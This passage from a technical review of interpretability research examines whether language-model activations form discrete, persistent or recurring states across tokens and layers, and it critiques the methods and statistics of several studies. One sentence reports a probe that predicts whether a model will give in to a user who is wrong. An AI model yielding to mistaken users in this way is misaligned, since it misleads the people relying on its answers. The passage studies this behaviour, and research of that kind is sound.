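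A generator with few hidden states can require many belief states. Suppose a generator has two hidden states, A and B, switches between them with a probability of 10% at each step, and emits the letter matching its current state 80% of the time. An observer initially assigns a 50% probability to state A. After the observer sees one A and accounts for the possible switch that follows, the probability is 74%. It rises to about 84% after a second A and about 86% after a third. If a B follows the first A, the probability drops to about 43% rather than returning to 50%. The probability depends on the whole sequence, so the number of possible belief states can double with every token.

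In general, the observer updates the belief $\eta$ after a token $x$ by

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},$$

where each entry of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of emitting $x$ while moving from one hidden state to another, and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. The main experiment used a generator called Mess3, with three hidden states and three tokens. Its belief states are points in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one of the hidden states. They form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself at every scale.

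Shai and colleagues then looked for this pattern in the 64-dimensional residual stream. They fitted a linear map from the activations to the belief states, and the projected activations reproduced the fractal closely. A map fitted on 20% of the activations had a similar error on the other 80%, and since it contains only 195 numbers, it couldn't have memorized them. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, all the projected activations landed in the centre of the triangle. The pattern also emerged gradually during training.

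The fractal has no single correct number of clusters. The update after each token maps the whole triangle into a smaller area, so the fractal has one part for each possible last token. Each part contains three smaller parts, one for each possible token before that. If the parts don't overlap, three clusters would correspond to the last token, nine to the last two tokens and 27 to the last three, and the number would keep growing with the budget. None of these numbers would be evidence that the generator has three hidden states, because the clusters correspond to recent tokens.

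For other sources, a finite list of states is enough. In Tamkin and colleagues' digit strings, each state of the machine appears in the text as a two-digit number, so a reader who has seen both digits knows the state. Shai and colleagues also tested a generator called RRXOR, whose observer needs exactly 36 belief states. The linear map recovered all 36 from the transformer's activations, but only when all layers were combined. The final layer can drop distinctions that don't affect the next token. Clustering the activations of one layer could therefore miss states that the network represents, even when the list is finite.

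## Repetition across token positions

Most of the tests so far ignore token order. Shuffling a text's activations changes neither the error of a K-means code nor the distances between clusters, so these tests can't show whether a state lasts for a sentence or comes back a page later. If states work like the steps of a program, they should persist, recur or both.

A state returns if the model leaves it and gets back to it later. It lasts if consecutive tokens keep the same label for a while. There is also a weaker kind of repetition, in which no state lasts but one part of the activation does. The subject of a passage might add the same vector $s$ to every activation while the rest, $f_t$, changes from token to token:

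$$x_t=s+f_t .$$

Suppose $s$ accounts for 20% of the variance and the $f_t$ are unrelated to one another. A K-means label would then mostly follow $f_t$ and change at nearly every token, even though $s$ stays the same throughout the passage. An encoder could save bits by sending $s$ once per passage, but not by sending a K-means label for each token.

### Autocorrelation

Autocorrelation measures how similar a signal is to itself some steps earlier. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, define it for the activations of layer $\ell$ as

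$$c_\ell(\tau)=\mathbb E\big[\phi_{T-\tau}\cdot\phi_T\big],$$

where $T$ is the position of a reference token and $\tau$ is the lag, the number of tokens one goes back. $\phi$ is the activation after subtracting the mean activation at its position and rescaling so that the average squared length is 1. The autocorrelation is 1 at lag 0 and falls to 0 once activations are unrelated.

For a list of discrete states, this has a simple meaning. If every activation were one of several perpendicular vectors of equal length, the formula would reduce to

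$$c(\tau)=\frac{P(\text{same state at both positions})-q}{1-q},$$

where $q$ is the probability that two unrelated tokens share a state. An autocorrelation of 0.2 could therefore mean that the exact same state recurs in a fifth of cases beyond chance. But the sum $s+f_t$ above also has an autocorrelation of 0.2, at every lag within the passage, and there no activation ever recurs. To tell the two apart, one has to know what the persistent part consists of.

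### A grammar with known hidden variables

Cagnetta and Acevedo first used artificial sentences whose hidden structure they knew. A grammar generates each sentence by starting with one symbol and replacing every symbol with a pair in each of five rounds, which yields 32 tokens. Each level has 32 possible symbols, and each symbol can turn into any of eight pairs. A symbol one level above the tokens produces two of them, a symbol two levels up produces four, and so on. They trained a five-layer transformer on these sentences until its predictions were almost as good as the grammar allows.

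The network can identify the symbol behind four tokens only once all four have appeared. That symbol then summarizes everything about the four tokens that helps to predict later ones, so the network should keep it until the larger block around it is complete and the symbol one level up replaces it. At position 31, the symbols worth keeping are those for tokens 29–30, 25–28 and 17–24. They became available at positions 30, 28 and 24, so the autocorrelation should drop after lags 1, 3 and 7. In layer 4, it fell by a factor of 7 between lags 3 and 4 and by a factor of 13 between lags 7 and 8.

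To see how much of the autocorrelation these symbols account for, Cagnetta and Acevedo used regression to write each activation as a sum of vectors, one for the value of each of the 63 symbols in the sentence, including the tokens. The predicted vectors accounted for 55–95% of the autocorrelation in layer 4 over the first seven lags. This share was lowest at the first three lags, where much of the remainder came from parts of the activation that depend on several symbols jointly. The regression used different sentences from those used to train the network and to measure the autocorrelation, but the result comes from a single grammar and a single training run.

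These symbols persist only in the weaker sense. When the network completes tokens 17–24, the vector for their symbol accounts for 52% of the variance in layer 4. Seven tokens later it accounts for 1.3%, while the current token alone accounts for 36%. A cluster label would have changed several times in between. Even a trace this faint, which hardly affects which centroid is nearest, can produce a visible autocorrelation, up to $\sqrt{0.52\times 0.013}\approx 0.08$ if the vectors at the two positions point the same way.

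The untrained network also had autocorrelation, which was the same at every lag and grew with depth, from 0.013 in layer 1 to 0.066 in layer 4. It came from nearly uniform attention, which also made tokens in untrained ALBERT look alike. Training removed this flat component and built up the steps one at a time, as the network learned successive levels of the grammar.

### Persistence in real models

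Natural text has no known list of hidden symbols, so Cagnetta and Acevedo used SAE features instead. They studied Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Pythia-160M, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B on WikiText and The Pile. They clipped extreme values so that massive activations would not dominate the averages.

In every model, deeper layers had higher autocorrelation at any given lag. In the shallowest layers, it decayed within a few tokens. In the deepest, it levelled off and stayed flat across the whole context, which looks like a very long memory. But the flat part is an offset that all tokens of a text share. With $m$ as the average activation of one text, write

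$$\phi_t=m+\delta_t .$$

Shuffling the tokens of each text makes the autocorrelation almost exactly $\mathbb E\|m\|^2$ at every lag. Subtracting $m$ from each activation removes the flat tail. The remaining autocorrelation, summed over lags, grows through roughly the first half of the network and then stops growing. Deep layers therefore carry more information common to a whole text, such as its subject or language, but the part that varies within a text doesn't become steadily slower with depth.

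Most individual features stay active for only a token or two at a time. In Gemma 2 2B, Cagnetta and Acevedo measured how many consecutive tokens the 1,000 most frequently active features in each layer stayed active. The average run was 1.1 tokens at the first layer and rose to only 1.8. A feature that is active on a fraction $f$ of tokens, independently each time, has an average run of $1/(1-f)$, or about 1.03–1.08 tokens for the 3–7% typical here. When they shuffled the tokens within each text, the runs averaged 1.1–1.3, so token order does matter. Some of the short runs may be artefacts, because a weakly active feature can drop out for one token when the SAE sets small strengths to zero. Ignoring such one-token gaps lengthened the average run by 10–44%, depending on the layer and model.

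Average run length and summed autocorrelation were correlated at 0.86 across the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, and at 0.94 after subtracting each text's mean. This could be because both change with depth, so Cagnetta and Acevedo also removed features from the activations. They picked 500 of the longest runs of very persistent features in a deep layer, deleted the feature's direction $w$ from every token of the run except the last, and recomputed the autocorrelation between these tokens and the last one. Deleting a single feature lowered the autocorrelation by 3–13%, and deleting every active feature lowered it by 44–68%. Deleting a feature that was active at the start of the run but did not persist changed it by less than 1%.

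The contrast with the control is close to a mathematical necessity. Deleting the direction $w$ from the activation at position $t$ changes its dot product with the last activation, at position $e$, by

$$-\frac{(\phi_t\cdot w)(\phi_e\cdot w)}{\|w\|^2},$$

which is large only if both activations have a sizeable component along $w$. A feature that is active at both positions must pass this test, and one that is inactive at position $e$ will normally fail it. The sizes tell us more. Even within its longest runs, one persistent feature accounts for at most about an eighth of the similarity between tokens, so what persists is spread over many features. The deletion is also a calculation on stored activations. It doesn't show that the model's later layers use the persistent part.

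### Slow directions

SAEs are not trained to find persistent directions, and one can search for these directly. In a preliminary experiment on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a researcher looked for directions $w$ that maximize

$$\frac{\sum_k w^\top C_k\,w}{w^\top C_0\,w},$$

where $C_k$ is the covariance between activations $k$ tokens apart and $C_0$ is the ordinary covariance. The numerator rewards a direction along which earlier and later activations agree. The denominator stops the search from simply choosing directions with high variance. The data were 5,000 web documents of 1,024 tokens each, with 4,000 for fitting, 500 for validation and 500 for testing.

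Each direction's timescale was the lag at which its autocorrelation first fell below a threshold. The calculation subtracted the document's average, so a constant offset like $m$ could not produce a long timescale. A tenth of the 256 fitted directions had timescales of at least about 17 tokens on held-out documents. The corresponding figure was 1 token for both random and PCA directions. About 31 directions accounted for 80% of the total timescale beyond that of a typical random direction. Shuffling the tokens within each document reduced the 17-token figure to 1, so a document's vocabulary alone can't explain the long timescales.

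The 31 directions form a slow subspace. Random mixtures of them had a median timescale of 25 tokens, compared with 1.5 for random mixtures of the top 31 PCA directions. A few of the directions account for most of the persistence. Mixtures of the five slowest had a median timescale of 116 tokens, compared with 14 for mixtures of the 15 fastest.

Combinations of PCA directions can be slow even though no single PCA direction is. Suppose ten PCA coordinates have equal variance, and each gets a tenth of its variance from the same slow signal. Each coordinate then has a long-range autocorrelation of only 0.1 and counts as fast. The right weighted sum of all ten can recover the slow signal completely, but PCA treats each position separately, so it doesn't favor that sum over any other.

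To check whether slow information also exists elsewhere, the researcher found slow directions in one set of documents and a second batch in a separate set of 800. Removing the first set's directions from the activations almost eliminated the persistence of the second batch, while removing random directions barely affected it. This is a good held-out test of whether slow structure carries over to new documents from the same source. But removing an equal number of top PCA directions worked just as well, although the 31 slow directions have only about half their energy in the top 256 PCA directions. The test also seems to have removed 256 directions each time, since the random set had that many and the sets were matched in size, so it doesn't show that 31 directions hold all the slow information.

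The slow directions mostly tracked the kind of web page: its register, subject area, formatting, or boilerplate such as privacy notices. One would expect these properties to stay constant over a passage. There was no clear case of a variable that the model updates as it reasons, such as a running count, though ordinary web pages may be a poor place to look for one. The experiment covered one layer of one model and one source of text.

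This evidence supports the subspace account of compression more than the strong claim. A few coordinates change slowly and could be sent less often than the others. We can't tell from the timescales alone how many bits this would save, because a direction can change very slowly and still account for a negligible share of the variance.

### Temporal sparse autoencoders

An ordinary SAE encodes each token separately, so it has to describe the slow part again at every position. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Priors in Time*, built a temporal SAE that splits each activation in two:

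$$x_t = D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t}.$$

The predictable and novel parts share a dictionary of directions, $D$. An attention layer computes the predictable code $z_{p,t}$ as a weighted average of codes for earlier tokens. The novel code $z_{n,t}$ describes what is left over. Only this code has to be sparse, with few active features, as in an ordinary SAE.

A temporal SAE trained on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B explained 73–79% of the variance on stories, web text and code, about the same as the best ordinary SAE. The predictable part made up 74–80% of the reconstruction's size but explained only 11–17% of the variance on its own, while the novel part alone explained 64–66%. A component can be large and explain little variance if it is nearly the same for all tokens, so the predictable part may be partly reproducing the average activation.

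To test whether the split separates slow from fast content, Lubana and colleagues treated the activations of a text as a signal over time and divided it by frequency into a slow and a fast half with equal energy. They then compared the pattern of similarities between tokens in each half with the pattern in each code:

| Part of the signal | Ordinary SAEs | Predictable code | Novel code |
|---|---|---|---|
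| Slow half | 0.35–0.37 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Fast half | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.75 |

Ordinary SAEs capture some of the slow signal but mostly the fast one. In a children's story, clustering their codes grouped tokens by wording, so every "and" was close to the others wherever it occurred. Clusters of the predictable code instead matched events in the story, such as finding a case and opening it.

The predictable code is smooth partly because it is a weighted average of earlier tokens, which can't change much from one token to the next unless the weights do. With uniform weights, the code at position 500 would move about 1/500 of the way from the previous code toward the newest token. Matching the boundaries between events is harder because a plain average would blur them, but the evidence that the code matches them consists largely of individual stories.

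Lubana and colleagues also found that the best linear combination of the preceding 500 activations explained up to 80% of an activation's variance. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so 500 random directions would explain about 22% of the variance if activations varied equally in all directions. But activations vary mostly in a smaller number of directions, so 500 activations from an unrelated document might also explain a good deal of the variance. Comparing against that baseline would be more informative, because only the difference would measure what persists within a text.

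The estimated intrinsic dimension of the activations rose steadily with position in the text. If this is right, activations late in a text vary in more ways than early ones, and a codebook that works for the first 20 tokens may not be large enough for the 500th. Such estimates are less reliable in high dimensions, but the increase did not appear in a version of the data with the same statistics at every position.

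### Representational Effective Theory

*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) is the most direct attempt to find lasting, labelled states. Representational Effective Theory (RET) applies the thermodynamic idea that a few large-scale quantities, such as temperature and pressure, can follow laws that don't refer to individual molecules. In the main experiment, RET learns large-scale quantities from the layer 11 activations of GPT-OSS-20B as the model solves mathematics problems.

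1. An encoder, which is a one-layer transformer, takes the activations of all tokens up to position $t$ and compresses them into 128 numbers, the macrostate $z_t$. Each single activation has 2,880 numbers.
2. A small predictor network receives only $z_t$ and has to predict $z_{t+1}$. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the error. The target $z_{t+1}$ comes from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which helps to prevent the trivial solution of giving every token the same macrostate.
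3. After training, K-means divides the macrostates of the training texts into 64 clusters. A second procedure merges clusters with similar centroids into 12 groups.
4. GPT-5.4 names the clusters and groups after seeing typical passages from a separate validation set.
5. Ustaomeroglu and Qu then label a third set of texts, which played no part in the training or naming.

The groups have names such as problem restatement, symbolic transformation, case analysis, explicit verification and final exposition. In one test response to an inequality problem, the model starts in problem restatement and then spends a long stretch in symbolic transformation. It leaves that group three times for exploratory search, at remarks such as "Wait, we already added 6". It then checks some values and writes out the answer.

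For comparison, Ustaomeroglu and Qu applied the same clustering to raw activations, PCA coordinates and SAE features. They also tested another temporal SAE, by Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, which is trained to give a fifth of its features similar values on neighbouring tokens. The baselines' clusters changed partway through reasoning steps and largely followed wording, as expected from the word-bound clusters in Qwen3-8B.

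| Representation | Self-prediction on held-out text | Average run in one response | Interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RET | 0.91–0.98 | 7.3 tokens | 5.74 |
| Temporal SAE, clustered | 0.45–0.71 | 4.6 tokens | 4.09 |
| Raw activations, PCA or SAE | 0.57–0.79 (best of the three) | 2.2–2.6 tokens | 3.52 (SAE features, without clustering) |

The run lengths come from a single response and are less extreme than the coloured plots of the trajectories suggest. Runs in the raw activations average 2.2–2.6 tokens, so the label changes at about four tokens in ten. Raw activations do persist somewhat, since 12 equally common groups in random order would give an average run of 1.09 tokens. RET's labels are also less stable than the phrase "phase of reasoning" implies. For five of the groups, the paper lists average runs of 2.9–4.7 tokens over 3,000 validation documents, though these figures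 seem to count the 64 finer clusters, which change more often than the 12 groups.

Self-prediction is the share of variance in the next representation that a network can predict from the current one. It is a fair measure, computed on held-out data. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried eight predictor sizes for every method, so the baselines' lower scores are not due to a predictor that was too small. The ranges cover two models, GPT-OSS-20B and Pythia-160M, each on mathematics problems and children's stories.

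To compute the interpretability score, the researchers divided each of 100 test responses into windows of 50 tokens and recorded the most common RET group in each window. Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote two short descriptions of how the model's work progressed, one from the text and one from the sequence of group names alone. Five other models from the Claude and Gemini families rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 1 to 10. All five gave RET the highest average rating, although those averages ranged from 4.0 to 6.8.

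An average of 5.74 is just below what the judges' instructions define as "moderate overlap". It is hard to say how much of this score comes from the sequence of groups being accurate. Most solutions to mathematics problems begin by restating the problem and end by presenting an answer, so a generic description would overlap with most of them. Scoring each description against the text of a different response would give the right baseline. The comparison with ordinary SAE features is also uneven, because each feature's label was just five tokens that activated it strongly, while each RET group had a name and a sentence of explanation. The clustered temporal SAE, which scored 4.09, is the better comparison because it had the same number of groups as RET. An unclustered version, which reported one feature per window, scored higher, at 4.86.

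### Stability that the objective rewards

RET's training objective is to make the next macrostate predictable, so a high self-prediction score mostly confirms that the training worked. An encoder can reach such a score without finding any states. Suppose it ignored all structure and returned the average of the last $W$ activations, and suppose these activations were pure noise:

$$z_t=\frac1W\sum_{i=0}^{W-1}x_{t-i}.$$

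Two consecutive averages share $W-1$ of their $W$ terms, so their correlation is $(W-1)/W$. The best possible prediction of the next average from the current one then explains a share

$$R^2=\Big(\frac{W-1}{W}\Big)^2$$

of the variance. For $W=25$, this is 92%. Averages over 21 to 95 tokens of noise would cover the whole range of RET's scores. The baselines had no such advantage, since each of them encodes one token at a time. A running average with a long window should therefore have been among the baselines for self-prediction.

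Some of the other tests include a running average, though only over four tokens. Ustaomeroglu and Qu gave Pythia-160M texts in which the scene changes abruptly, for instance from a soccer goal to a rainstorm to a library. On three of these texts, they scored how clearly the similarity between tokens drops at a change of scene. RET scored 0.65–0.68, the four-token average 0.20–0.33 and the temporal SAE 0.10–0.18. A longer average would be smoother, but 12 tokens after a change of scene, half of a 25-token average would still come from the old scene. RET's macrostates changed quickly at the boundary and stayed similar within each scene, a combination that inertia alone can't explain. They also grouped occurrences of "and" by scene, while the other methods grouped them together regardless of scene.

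On exam questions from many subjects, the same encoder's macrostates grouped by subject, while raw activations, PCA coordinates and SAE features grouped by part of speech. RET therefore does more than smooth the activations, because it keeps information about the context and discards much of the information specific to the current word.

The encoder is itself a transformer layer with access to the whole text so far, so it can compute quantities that no single activation contains. Two tokens could share a macrostate even if their layer 11 activations had little in common, and tokens with identical activations could have different macrostates because of the preceding text. The 12 groups therefore don't correspond to regions of activation space. RET also never reconstructs the activations, so its scores don't measure how much of an activation a group label could replace. Training the same encoder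 on the token vectors that enter the model's first layer would help to separate structure in the text from structure in the model's computation. If the resulting groups were equally good, the groups would mainly be a summary of the text.

Predictability also does not guarantee that a macrostate contains what matters for behaviour. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried to predict from the first 5–10% of a response whether a model would give in to a user who was wrong. Macrostates trained only to be predictable did better than chance but worse than those also trained on labelled examples of the behaviour.

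### Taxonomies of reasoning steps

Fixing in advance how much text each label covers also makes labels stable. The belief-action study did this by grouping sentence-averaged activations into 12 clusters. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* also uses sentence averages, and trains a deliberately small SAE on them to look for a small set of reasoning steps. Each sentence then gets one description for all its tokens, however much the activations change within it.

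Averaging does make slow content easier to find. In the earlier example, the shared vector $s$ held 20% of the variance and the rest changed independently from token to token. Over the 15 tokens of a typical sentence in the belief-action study, the variance of the changing part shrinks to a 15th, so the shared part now makes up

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.8/15}\approx 79\%$$

of what remains. Clusters that K-means could not find among single tokens may be obvious among such averages. But averaging also keeps everything that stays constant for longer than a sentence, including the subject of the problem. Clusters of sentence averages could therefore separate geometry from algebra where the researcher hoped to separate planning from checking. Subtracting the average activation of the whole response would remove most of that, for the same reason that it removed the flat tail in Cagnetta and Acevedo's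 measurements.

The belief-action study and RET both used GPT-OSS-20B and arrived at 12 categories, but the agreement means little because Ustaomeroglu and Qu describe 64 clusters and 12 groups as a practical choice and say that other numbers work with the same procedure. The two studies also gave the model different tasks. The small SAE is less restrictive than either clustering, since it can describe one sentence with a few directions at once. This suits a sentence that states a result and checks it, but it drops the assumption that the model is in exactly one state at a time. A direct comparison would apply all three methods to the same responses and measure how often two sentences that share a label under one method also share one under another. It would also need controls for wording, since a word such as "wait" alone could produce a cluster for self-correction.

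Even if a taxonomy passed these tests, its states might recur only by chance. The symbolic transformation group covers about 15% of all tokens, so it would come up repeatedly in a long response even if the runs followed one another at random. When the model returns to it after each interruption in the response about the inequality, it may therefore not be resuming a task as a program would, even though it looks that way. Shuffling the order of the runs while keeping their lengths would show how many returns to expect by chance. Stronger evidence would be activations that are more similar on either side of an interruption than in two unrelated stretches of algebra from the same response.

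## Repetition across layers

The strong claim also requires states to recur across layers. As a token moves through the layers, its activation should sometimes get a label that it, or another token, already had at a different layer. Activations at neighbouring layers look very similar, but this is weak evidence of recurring states because the residual stream makes them similar by construction.

### The similarity that addition guarantees

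Suppose each layer adds an update that is half as long as the current vector and perpendicular to everything already in it. By Pythagoras, the vector grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.25}\approx 1.118$, so its cosine with the previous layer is $1/1.118\approx 0.89$. For updates $r$ times as long as the current vector, the cosine between layers $n$ steps apart is

$$\cos(x_\ell,x_{\ell+n})=(1+r^2)^{-n/2}.$$

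With $r=0.5$, the cosine similarity with the starting vector falls to 0.26 after 12 layers. Neighbouring layers share 80% of their energy, but the starting vector contributes just 7% of the last layer's energy. Every layer in this example adds a direction that no earlier layer used, so nothing recurs, but a K-means label could still stay the same for several layers in a row.

A fair test therefore has to compare distant layers after subtracting each layer's mean, because a vector common to all tokens can make two layers look alike, just as it can make two tokens look alike. It also has to remove the massive activations behind the compression valleys and put the remaining activations on a common scale. In the example, activations become 3.8 times as long over 12 layers, so without rescaling, one direction would need several codebook entries at different lengths.

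One can then fit a single codebook to all layers and compare it with separate codebooks of the same total size. With a budget of 3,072 centroids and 12 layers, each separate codebook gets 256, while the shared one offers all 3,072 at every layer. The best shared codebook can never have a higher error on the fitting data, because it could simply contain all 12 separate lists. A low error is therefore not enough, and one has to check whether different layers use the same entries. With $S$ as the label and $L$ as the layer, the mutual information

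$$I(S;L)=H(S)-H(S\mid L)$$

is zero if every layer uses every entry equally often. If the layers are equally represented and no entry occurs at more than one of them, it is $\log_2 12\approx 3.6$ bits. Nobody seems to have run this test with K-means on all layers of a language model, but there is a close equivalent for SAE features.

### One dictionary for all layers

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single SAE on the activations of every layer. Each activation was a separate training example, with no indication of its layer. They gave all activations the same scale and left out special tokens such as the beginning-of-text token. In the main experiments, the dictionary had 64 times as many features as an activation has dimensions, with 32 active at a time.

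For Pythia-70M, they also trained a separate SAE on each layer and tested it on the others. The table gives the FVU on test data, leaving out the model's last layer:

| Dictionary | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same layer | 6.7% | 10.1% | 10.2% | 9.1% | 13.6% |
| Trained on all layers | 6.9% | 11.2% | 12.1% | 10.4% | 13.7% |
| Trained on a neighbouring layer | 29.6% | 38.0–42.7% | 33.8–47.3% | 40.4–43.9% | 47.4% |
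| Trained on the farthest layer | 86.5% | 77.8% | 57.0–63.4% | 66.0% | 67.6% |

A dictionary trained on a neighbouring layer leaves three to five times as much variance unexplained as one trained on the layer itself. Part of this gap may come from differences in mean activation between layers, since each SAE learns a constant offset for the layer it trains on. Even so, a dictionary that captured states or features common to all layers should have transferred much better.

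The shared dictionary does almost as well as the five separate ones, with an average FVU of 10.9% against 9.9% and an average splice cost of 0.39 against 0.37. This comparison favours the separate dictionaries, because each has as many features as the shared one (32,768). At equal total size, each would have only about 6,550. In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 experiment, doubling the dictionary lowered the error by about an eighth. If that rate applies here, the smaller separate dictionaries would have an average FVU of about 13%, which is higher than the shared dictionary's.

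To find out whether the layers really share features, Lawson and colleagues measured how each feature's activity spreads over layers. For feature $j$ and token $t$, they turned the strengths $f_j$ into a probability distribution:

$$P(L=\ell\mid t,j)=\frac{f_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'}f_j(x_{t,\ell'})}.$$

They then computed two ratios:

$$A=\frac{\mathbb E[\mathrm{Var}(L\mid J)]}{\mathrm{Var}(L)},\qquad B=\frac{\mathbb E[\mathrm{Var}(L\mid J,T)]}{\mathbb E[\mathrm{Var}(L\mid J)]}.$$

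$A$ is the spread of a feature's activity over layers, measured across many tokens, as a share of the spread for all features together. $B$ is the spread for one token, as a share of the feature's spread across many tokens. If a feature is active only at layer 3 for one token and only at layer 9 for another, this difference increases $A$ but adds nothing to the numerator of $B$.

Across 10 million test tokens, $A$ was 54–88% in eight models with up to about three billion parameters, so most features are not tied to one layer. $B$ was about 1–10%. Lawson and colleagues conclude that a feature is often active at a single layer for any given token, but that the layer varies between tokens.

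"A single layer" is a little too strong for the deeper models. If activity is spread evenly over 24 layers, the total variance is about 48. With $A$ at 80%, a $B$ of 1–10% gives a variance of 0.4–3.8 for one token. A feature equally active at two to seven consecutive layers would have about that variance. The average could also come from many features active at one layer and a few active at many layers.

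Some features probably drop off the list while still present in the activation. In the example with perpendicular updates, anything written into the residual stream keeps its absolute size but shrinks relative to the whole vector, to about half after six layers. The SAE keeps only the 32 largest strengths, so newer features can displace an old one that no layer has removed. Projecting the activations onto the feature's direction would show whether this had happened.

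### Model size and alignment

$A$ broadly increased with model size, and so did the cosines between neighbouring layers after mean subtraction. The entropy of each feature's distribution over layers also rose slightly in the Pythia models. The share of layers at which a feature is active for at least 0.1% of tokens did not rise; the paper's text describes a decrease, but a figure caption describes no clear trend.

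The fixed threshold makes the third measure unreliable for comparing models of different sizes. A feature in the Pythia-70M dictionary is active for 32/32,768 of activations on average, or just under 0.1%. Pythia-1.4B has activations four times as wide and therefore four times as many features, but still only 32 active at once, so the average drops to 0.024%. A feature with this average frequency at every layer would never reach the threshold. The other two measures avoid this problem but give conflicting results as the dictionary grows, since the spread measured by $A$ increases while the entropy tends to fall.

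Features might also persist while their directions change with depth. A feature for French text could point one way at layer 5 and a slightly different way at layer 6. A shared dictionary would then probably need several similar copies of each feature. Lawson and colleagues found pairs of similar directions only slightly more often than among random vectors, and much less often than in an artificial dictionary made of noisy copies. This makes small rotations unlikely, but larger ones would not produce similar pairs.

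They also tried to undo such changes before training with the tuned lens, which learns a linear map and an offset for each layer. These take activations into the final layer's space, so that the resulting predictions match the model's own. Over many tokens, the aligned activations shared fewer features, with $A$ at 37–41%, whereas they should have shared more if the layers differed mainly in their frame of reference. The spread for a single token increased, but the increase looks modest in the published plots.

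The effect on the model's predictions was inconsistent. The average splice cost of the shared SAE fell from 0.57 to 0.27 in Pythia-70M but rose from 0.41 to 0.83 in Pythia-410M. In Pythia-160M it fell to −0.08, so the reconstruction errors must have slightly improved the predictions by chance.

Alignment didn't help the separate dictionaries work on other layers either. In Pythia-70M, FVU was higher with the tuned lens than without it for 18 of the 20 pairs of different training and test layers. This is evidence against a simple change of frame, but it isn't decisive, because the tuned lens matches predictions and may distort the rest of the activation. Fitting a rotation directly between the activations of two layers would be a better test.

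### A codebook between two layers

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* uses a true one-label code, with 400 codebook vectors. It takes activations from one layer and tries to rebuild those of a higher one:

1. An encoder mixes each lower-layer activation with a learned transformation of itself. The transformed part has a weight of at most one half, so the result stays fairly close to the original.
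2. The code for the result is one of the nearest codebook vectors. During training, the method picks at random among the nearest five, with closer vectors more likely, so that more of the codebook comes into use.
3. A six-layer transformer receives the codes for the whole text and predicts the higher-layer activations. It also has access to the encoder's uncompressed output.

The study used layers 8 and 12 in BERT and RoBERTa, 28 and 32 in Llama-2-7B, and 32 and 36 in Qwen2.5-3B. The texts were movie reviews, online comments labelled as toxic or not, and news articles in four categories.

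The decoder has access to the uncompressed activations, so a good reconstruction would not show that the codes alone are enough. The codes also label only the lower layer, so testing whether a state recurs at the higher layer would require labeling both layers with the same codebook and comparing how often they use each entry. The study's evidence is instead about what the codes mean.

For each codebook vector, the researchers measured label purity, the share of its words that come from the most common class of text. Average purity was 0.60–0.76 for movie reviews and comments, against a stated chance level of 0.50, and 0.35–0.47 for news, against 0.25. But chance purity is higher for vectors with few words, and the study included vectors with as few as five. Five words with random labels from two equally common classes have an expected purity of 0.69, compared with 0.54 for 100 words. Words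 from the same sentence also share a label, which raises purity if they tend to be assigned to the same vector. The lower scores may therefore be close to chance.

Examples of single words are more persuasive. In RoBERTa, "entertainment" got one code in a negative review and another in a positive one. Of the words with the first code, 91% came from negative reviews, and 97% of the words with the second came from positive reviews. Across all models and datasets, the most common code for a word depended on the text's label for 28–76% of content words. These codes therefore describe more than the current word, unlike many of the clusters in earlier sections. However, RoBERTa and BERT had extra training to predict these labels, so a strong separation by label is less surprising in those models.

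The researchers then asked four language models to rate how well the words or sentences behind each code explained a prediction. On a scale from 1 to 3, the cross-layer codes averaged 1.89, a single-layer version 1.82, a cross-layer SAE 1.80 and ordinary clustering 1.68. The paper says judges ranked the method first in 66.7% of comparisons; these were pairwise comparisons of average ratings. Predicting a higher layer improved the average by only 0.07 over the single-layer version, and the judges agreed only weakly on the news articles.

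In another test, 14 people saw word clouds for 19 movie-review sentences and guessed whether the model had classified each sentence as positive or negative. They matched the model's prediction 78% of the time with the cross-layer codes and 54% with clustering, a gap of four or five sentences. People agreed strongly about the cross-layer codes, so the 266 answers are not much more informative than 19 independent ones. The test suggests that the codes are easier to interpret than the clusters, but it can't show that using two layers is the reason, because it left out the single-layer version.

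### The same neighbours in different models

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared layers without fitting a codebook or a dictionary. They gave 2,048 web texts to 24 models with one to 70 billion parameters and recorded the last token's activation at every layer. For each text, they found the ten other texts with the most similar activations. The similarity of two layers, in the same model or in different ones, is the average share of these ten neighbours that they have in common:

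$$M(f,g)=\frac{1}{10\,|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big|N_f(x)\cap N_g(x)\big| .$$

Here $D$ is the set of texts, and $N_f(x)$ is the set of ten nearest neighbours of text $x$ at layer $f$. Random neighbours would give a score of about 0.005.

One text about a series of ice-climbing courses illustrates the result. Layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of the text's ten neighbours. Many of these neighbours ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six, but all ten of the text's neighbours at layer 30 of Llama were different from those at layer 10.

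In general, neighbours changed with depth within each model, while layers at about the same proportional depth in two models had similar neighbours. The agreement was about as high in the middle as at either end. The early layers of Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, matched those of Mistral-7B, which has 32, almost one to one, but many middle layers of the larger model corresponded to a few in the smaller one. The late layers were all fairly similar to one another, so the match there was less specific. This may be related to deeper layers carrying more information common to the whole text.

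In all 276 combinations of models, layers at corresponding depths were more similar than other pairs of layers. Wolfram and Schein tested this by scrambling blocks of the similarity tables, which preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers. The largest p-value was 0.005 with blocks of five by five layers and 0.015 with ten by ten. The combinations are not independent confirmations, since many of the models belong to the same families and were probably trained on similar web text. But they include Falcon Mamba, which isn't a transformer, so attention can't be the whole explanation.

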